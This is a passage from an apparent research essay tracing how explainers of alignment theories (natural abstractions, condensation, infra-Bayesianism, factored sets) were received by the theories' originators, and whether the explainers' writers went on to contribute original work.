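Wentworth answered most of the criticisms one by one, some in only a sentence or two. He basically agreed with the criticism about the size of the summary, and wrote that he had been "a bit overexcited at the time and made too strong a claim". His intuitions from physics had led him to assume that a quantity conserved over long distances would be low-dimensional, but he now thought this was arguably false in general.

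He also accepted that the theorems concern infinite distances, whereas useful concepts work at finite ones. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth replied that he had been working on finite cases for a couple of months. Jenner or one of the other two answered that most of the work probably remained to be done, and Wentworth conceded that it had turned out harder than he expected.

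Wentworth and the critic continued to disagree about how to divide a system into variables. If two particles are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right, each particle's position gives information about the other's. But a physicist may describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then this shared information can vanish. Wentworth thought physics favours one description, because forces act locally. The critic replied that physicists use centres of mass all the time, so it wasn't obvious which descriptions locality rules out.

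Lang's theorem is, roughly, that if a few numbers summarise everything a large, sparsely connected system reveals about its parameters, then most of the system follows an exponential family, a particularly convenient type of distribution. Lang's proof holds. Wentworth had announced a proof that natural abstractions always lead to such distributions, but he told the three writers that this proof was wrong and that he thought the claim itself was 80 percent likely to be false. They published this, so readers of his earlier posts could learn that he had changed his mind.

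Wentworth has since concentrated on natural latents. A latent variable is a hidden quantity that someone posits to explain what they observe, and a natural latent is one whose information appears in many places. The *Natural abstractions* entry in Shallow Review, an online survey of AI safety research, lists a paper on natural latents by Wentworth and David Lorell. The critique had already covered an earlier version of this idea, so it isn't clear that the critique influenced the change of focus.

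Looking back, one of the three writers, evidently Jenner, was proud of the list of claims and stood by the criticisms. But Jenner doubted that the post had been very useful, because people by then discussed natural abstractions much less. Jenner also regretted not making clear how much less optimistic the three were than Wentworth.

### Notebooks at an information desk

Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, condensation, has similar aims to Wentworth's. Abram Demski published *Condensation* on 9 November 2025 to popularise it, and referred readers to Eisenstat's paper for the full mathematics. Jan Kirchner, who apparently wrote *Elementary condensation* (2026), described Eisenstat's paper as "forty pages of math".

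The theory starts from a weakness in data compression. A well-compressed file is short, but answering a single question usually means unpacking all of it. Eisenstat instead asks how to organise information so that as little as possible has to be fetched for whatever questions come up.

Demski explained this with an information desk. The answers are in notebooks, and each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The only cost is the total amount of text fetched. Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics each need 20 pages of their own and the same 30 pages on differential equations. The clerk then has to fetch the following number of pages:

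| Arrangement | Fluids only | Populations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| One complete notebook per subject | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A shared notebook and two short ones | 50 | 50 | 70 |

The third arrangement is never worse than the others and makes differential equations a separate concept. One reader assumed that one notebook per question would be best, which would make for a poor model of latent variables. The reply was that it usually isn't best. The table shows why it matters that visitors can ask several questions together.

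In Eisenstat's paper, the notebooks are latent variables, and entropy, the standard measure of the average information in a variable, replaces the page count. The total entropy of the variables used to answer a set of questions can't be lower than the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this limit for every set. Demski gave a table for translating between his notebooks and the paper's variables.

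Demski also described Eisenstat's main theorem, under which people who condense the same data well will end up with approximately equivalent variables and can translate between their concepts. This summary is fair, but it leaves out the conditions. *Research directions in condensation*, a 2026 research agenda almost certainly by Eisenstat, explains that a one-to-one match requires near-perfect condensations whose variables differ enough in which questions they help to answer. If the variables don't differ enough, each of one person's variables is still determined by a small group of the other's.

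The agenda's example is a random walk, in which someone repeatedly steps left or right at random. One person summarises the walk by recording the position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another divides the walk at slightly different times. Their records don't match one to one, but a few of the second person's are enough to estimate any of the first person's well. As Demski wrote, the two people can translate without having the same concepts.

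Demski acknowledged weaknesses in the theory, including that it isn't a very good model of how people think. He developed some of its ideas further in *Condensation and relevance*, which he wrote after conversations with Eisenstat. *A summary of condensation*, apparently by Jeremy Gillen and a co-author named Chiang, compares the theory with natural latents and recommends reading the paper itself.

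Eisenstat's agenda refers readers who want more context to both of Demski's posts, as well as Gillen and Chiang's and Kirchner's. This is a mild endorsement, since it recommends four posts at once and doesn't comment on their accuracy. Eisenstat also thanks Gillen for comments on the agenda, so at least two of the recommended writers were in direct contact with him.

### Did deeper work get fuller replies?

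| Account | What the writers did with the proofs | Originator's public response |
|---|---|---|
| Xu | Replaced them with informal trading arguments | No known response |
| Flint | Programmed the algorithm | A short statement that it was mostly accurate |
| Chan, Lang and Jenner | Restated and proved two theorems | Answers to most of the criticisms, some of them brief |
| Demski | Left them to the paper | A recommendation along with three other posts |

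The writers who did the most mathematics got the most detailed reply, but they were also the only ones of the four to publish a list of objections. Wentworth's reply addressed those objections and hardly mentioned the proofs. Originators may be more likely to answer a critic than to check a friendly account. Infra-Bayesianism fits this explanation, since Kosoy wrote at length to Matolcsi, who had criticised her programme.

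The mathematics still helped by making the objections precise enough for Wentworth to concede particular claims. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum had a similar experience with another of his technical claims. Wentworth didn't accept the critic's point the first few times, when it was put abstractly, but only after the critic had worked through the claim and restated it clearly. The critic then wrote up the conversation as a dialogue and reported that Wentworth had found no important misrepresentation of his views in it.

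## Who went on to contribute to the theories

The work of ten people who explained infra-Bayesianism or finite factored sets between 2022 and 2025 is fairly easy to trace, because nearly everything they posted has a date. The table lists each person's explainer, any original work on the same theory, and any known tie to a mentor, employer or programme. Substantive criticism counts as original work, but exercises and further explanations do not.

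| Writer | Explainer | Original work on the theory | Known tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kehrenberg | March 2022 | None known | None |
| Kirchner | May 2022 | None known | None |
| Larsen | May 2022 | None known | Appel's fellowship project, summer 2022 |
| Parker | September 2022 | None known | Fellowship under Appel |
| Garrod | September 2022 | None known | Fellowship under Appel |
| Soto | November 2022 | None known | None |
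| Wache | December 2022 | *Factored space models*, December 2024 | Workshop at SERI MATS |
| Matolcsi | April 2023 | Critical posts, February and April 2023 | Fellowship under Kosoy |
| Lorxus | August 2023 | Prize entry, September 2023; joint paper, May 2026 | None at the time |
| Gelb | May to December 2025 | None known | Commissioned by MIRI, then at CORAL |

Lorxus and Wache published original work after their explainers. Matolcsi published his main criticism two months before his explainer, so explaining the theory can't have prepared him to criticize it. The other seven have no known original work on the theory they explained.

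Some of the seven may have done work that is hard to find. LessWrong's topic page for infra-Bayesianism doesn't name the writers of joint posts, and LessWrong members decide which posts belong there. The site's factored sets page lists Wache's explainer but not *Factored space models*, which she wrote with Garrabrant, Mayer and others, so anyone relying on that page would think she had stopped after one post.

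Some of the seven were also less likely to contribute than others. Soto explained PreDCA, which readers can follow without knowing the core of infra-Bayesianism. Gelb finished her sequence in December 2025, so she has had only ten months to publish anything further. Kirchner seems to have preferred explaining, since he apparently wrote an introduction to condensation in 2026.

### Lorxus, from explainer to mentor

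Lorxus posted *Untangling Infrabayesianism* on 1 August 2023, inviting questions, comments and job offers. Lorxus then posted a submission to the ALTER Prize on 30 September, the last day for entries.

ALTER, an organisation where Kosoy directs AI research, offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to her research programme. Entrants could work on infra-Bayesian logic, open questions in physicalism, learning when some mistakes are irreversible, or several other topics. An entry had to include a new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected new definition with many natural properties. Explainers were therefore ineligible, though they could win Wentworth's bounty that spring.

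The announcement's writer, evidently Kosoy, would choose three finalists. Each judge would give each finalist 0 to 4 points, and a finalist would need at least 12 of the 16 possible points to win the main prize. ALTER's staff and anyone it supported couldn't enter.

Kosoy held the contest mainly to hire researchers. She promised entrants no guidance and thought this an advantage, because the contest would identify people who needed little. She did expect to comment on well-written proposals, and she or Appel often answered technical questions on a chat server. Strangers could therefore enter the field without being selected first, but they had to do a piece of research with no assurance of being paid.

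The contest has no known public result, so it is hard to judge the quality of Lorxus's entry. The explainer doesn't seem to have led quickly to a job. In a forum comment, Lorxus mentioned "some fairly bad experiences" trying to get grants or a research position, but gave no details because the people who make those decisions read the site.

According to MATS's staff profile *Lorxus Rapoport*, Lorxus is Paul Rapoport, who has a doctorate in geometric group theory and moved into AI safety full-time in 2023. Rapoport has been a fellow at PIBBSS, a research programme, and a scholar at MATS, a training programme formerly called SERI MATS. They also led a group of about 30 people working on reinforcement learning with infra-Bayesianism in SPAR, a mentoring programme.

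That group produced the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. Aryal and colleagues name Rapoport as their mentor and the other fourteen writers as joint first authors. In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two machines that pay 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In a risky world, the better machine also has some chance of costing the agent 1,000. The agent doesn't know which machine is better or whether its world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which machine is better, but not to whether the world is risky.

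| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian agent whose expectations are badly wrong, but no better than one whose expectations are right. In mostly safe worlds, its caution significantly hurts its performance.

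### Starting from the contributors

Looking only at people who wrote explainers leaves out other contributors, such as Vinayak Pathak, who works at CORAL, Kosoy's research group. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), Kosoy and Pathak asked how much computation an infra-Bayesian learner needs.

In their setting, a learner chooses an action, called an arm, in each of T rounds. Each hypothesis gives a credal set of distributions over outcomes for each arm, and an adversary may choose any distribution in the true hypothesis's set. Kosoy had already proved that a learner can keep its regret to roughly √T in many such problems, but not that a computer could do this in a reasonable time.

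Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which it can. The arms and outcomes each fill a ball, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that link the chosen arm to the average outcome. Their simplest learner plays one arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes to remove most of the noise. If the average falls outside the region the learner treats as possible, the learner enlarges that region.

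Ignoring constants and logarithms, this learner's regret is n + T/√n. Over a million rounds, blocks of 10,000 make each term 10,000. Kosoy and Pathak's main algorithm reduces the total to about 1,000. They also proved that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so a fast method for them probably doesn't exist. This is part of the answer to Byrnes's 2021 question of whether infra-Bayesianism might be too hard to compute.

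The next table lists people who published what appears to be original work on a theory they didn't originate. It leaves out Matolcsi, Lorxus and Wache, who are in the first table.

| Contributor | Work | Known way in |
|---|---|---|
| Appel | Countably factored spaces, September 2021 | Already a co-originator of infra-Bayesianism |
| Pablo Villalobos | Infradistributions and causal abstraction, December 2022 | Not known |
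| Yegreg | Quantum logic, February 2023; quantum mechanics in physicalism, February 2024 | SERI MATS research sprint |
| Viktoria Malyasova | Population games, March 2023 | Not known; had tested Appel's exercises |
| Writers of "Infra-Bayesian Logic" | July 2023 | Not known |
| Mayer | Factored sets, July 2023 onwards | Bachelor's thesis |
| J Bostock | From factored sets to Pearl's diagrams, early 2024 | Not known |
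| hannagabor | "Infra-Bayesian haggling", May 2024 | MATS scholarship |
| Marcus Ogren | Physicalism without monotonicity, April 2025 | Not known |
| Aryal and colleagues | A working agent, May 2026 | SPAR, under Lorxus |
| Pathak | Computing with robust bandits, October 2026 | Works at CORAL |

None of these people is known to have credited an explainer with bringing them to the theory. Most of the documented routes involve a programme, a mentor or a job.

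Yegreg worked on quantum mechanics, which Kosoy had recommended to Filan in 2022 as a good test of infra-Bayesian physicalism, her theory of agents that describe the universe from the outside. Quantum mechanics gives probabilities for the result of any single measurement, but some quantities can't be measured together. In Kosoy's version, the universe measures everything. Her hypothesis fixes the usual probabilities for each quantity and leaves the correlations between quantities completely open.

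Under the theory's monotonicity principle, an agent can't count any computation as bad, so its worst case is the one in which the fewest computations run. Kosoy believed this would reproduce the usual predictions of quantum mechanics with one universe instead of many, but she had checked the details only in some simple cases. Ten months later, Yegreg posted work on quantum logic from a SERI MATS research sprint. The long post on quantum mechanics in physicalism followed a year later. Yegreg isn't known to have written an introduction to the theory first.

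The post on haggling is harder to classify because it is an explainer, but the idea it explains was new and unfinished. It was written on a MATS scholarship and expands one of Kosoy's drafts into something more accessible, partly for people looking for a research problem.

In this idea, agents play the same game together many times. Each agent has a list of hypotheses about what the others might do. From those not yet disproved, it picks one that would give it the highest reward if true, then acts on it until something contradicts it. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, both agents start by hoping to exploit the other. Both defect, which disproves their hypotheses, so each tries a less ambitious one. Similar agents might end up cooperating most of the time.

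The post proves that a sufficiently patient agent will do at least about as well as one of its hypotheses guarantees, if that hypothesis is true and no mistake in the game is permanent. The post only conjectures that two agents will usually reach an outcome that can't be improved for one without hurting the other.

Ogren's post *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also combines research with teaching. It first covers the basics, so that readers don't need Kosoy's original article, and then introduces new definitions that remove the monotonicity principle. Ogren probably included the explanation because the new result required it.

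### Recruits, practice and first assignments

A link between explaining a theory and contributing to it could arise in three ways. Explainers may attract readers who later do research. Writing an explainer may teach the writer enough to do research. Or people who already have a mentor may write explainers as a first task, in which case the mentoring could lead to both the explainer and any later research.

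There is little evidence that explainers recruit researchers. Aryal and colleagues cite two posts from *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, but Rapoport also taught them, and a citation doesn't show why they joined the project. Of the people in the table of contributors, only Aryal and colleagues and Pathak could have been recruited by Gelb's posts, because the others had published the work listed there before her first post in May 2025.

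Earlier explainers may still have helped some of those contributors. Malyasova is the most likely example, because she worked through Appel's exercises before posting on population games. ALTER included such games in its prize announcement and asked whether infra-Bayesianism helps agents that must learn about one another. But she had posted about another theorem under the infra-Bayesianism topic in April 2022, more than four months before the exercises came out. The exercises may have improved her grasp of the mathematics, but they probably didn't introduce her to the subject.

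Shah's newsletter summary, which he credited to Filan's interview, shows that an explainer can have a real effect without producing a researcher.

The evidence that explaining a theory prepares someone to contribute to it comes mainly from Lorxus. Apparently nobody assigned Lorxus the document, and the prize entry followed 60 days later. Translating the 2020 notation into a new one must have required close study, which would help with research. But Lorxus, a mathematician with a doctorate, might have entered the contest anyway, and the interval is short enough that Lorxus could have been working on both at once. There is stronger evidence that Lorxus passed on knowledge of the theory by teaching, since fourteen of the people taught published a paper.

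Appel is an earlier and better documented example. Kosoy and Appel recount that his attempt to combine Kosoy's scattered posts led to infra-Bayesianism, although he was able to work with Kosoy herself.

Wache fits two of the explanations. Her pictures came out of a distillation workshop, so a training programme gave her the task. Wentworth, who led the workshop, hadn't originated factored sets, so she wasn't apprenticed to Garrabrant. Writing the post may have taught her the theory, but it also gave her a reason to ask Garrabrant for feedback, and that contact could have mattered as much as the practice. They published together two years later.

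The largest group of explainers produced their explanations as first assignments. Parker and Garrod made their videos on a fellowship with Appel as their mentor, hannagabor worked from Kosoy's draft, and MIRI paid Gelb to write. Matolcsi's explanation also came out of work he had done under Kosoy, although he published it after his critical review.

Mentoring better explains why these people produced explainers than which of them went on to do research. Parker and Garrod put in hundreds of hours with an originator's help, yet neither is known to have done original work on the theory. They may never have intended to, since their fellowship was for making a video series, which they completed.

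A fair test of whether writing explainers helps people contribute would compare similar people who began with different tasks. SERI MATS provides one rough comparison. In the winter of 2022 to 2023, Wache wrote an explainer at a workshop, while Yegreg began with research in a sprint. Both later published original work. One pair is too few to tell whether explaining helps, particularly since they worked on different theories, but Yegreg's case suggests that a newcomer can do original work without writing an explainer first.

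Access to an originator may matter more than either task. Kosoy is research lead at CORAL and director of AI research at ALTER, so she was involved in the prize, the hiring and much of the mentoring. She also invited Filan's listeners to email her about collaborating. Most of the documented routes into infra-Bayesianism involve her or Appel. Rapoport's group is a partial exception, because its mentor was an outsider who had written an explainer.

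### People who stopped, and a critic

Fourteen of the roughly 30 people Rapoport led co-wrote the 2026 paper with Rapoport. The rest may have worked on other projects or lost interest, but people who give up on a theory rarely post to say so. The same uncertainty applies to every "None known" in the first table, where the writer may have left for a better job or decided the theory was useless.

Of the ten, only Matolcsi is known to have explained his disappointment at length. If others left for similar reasons without saying so, the public record makes learning the theory look more rewarding than it was.

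His criticism still counts as a contribution, and the part about physicalism concerned a problem that Kosoy, who originated the theory, took seriously. About a year after *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* appeared, a reviewer who was evidently Kosoy wrote that the strongest objection to the monotonicity principle was its apparent conflict with what people value. She had made little progress on physicalism since the article came out, because she had spent most of the year on regret bounds for bandits.

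Matolcsi pressed the same objection in 2023, and Ogren published definitions without the principle in 2025. Ogren may have started from Kosoy's own statement of the problem or from an unrecorded conversation, so it isn't certain that Matolcsi influenced the work. But Matolcsi and Kosoy had identified a specific fault for the next researcher to repair, which few of the introductions did.
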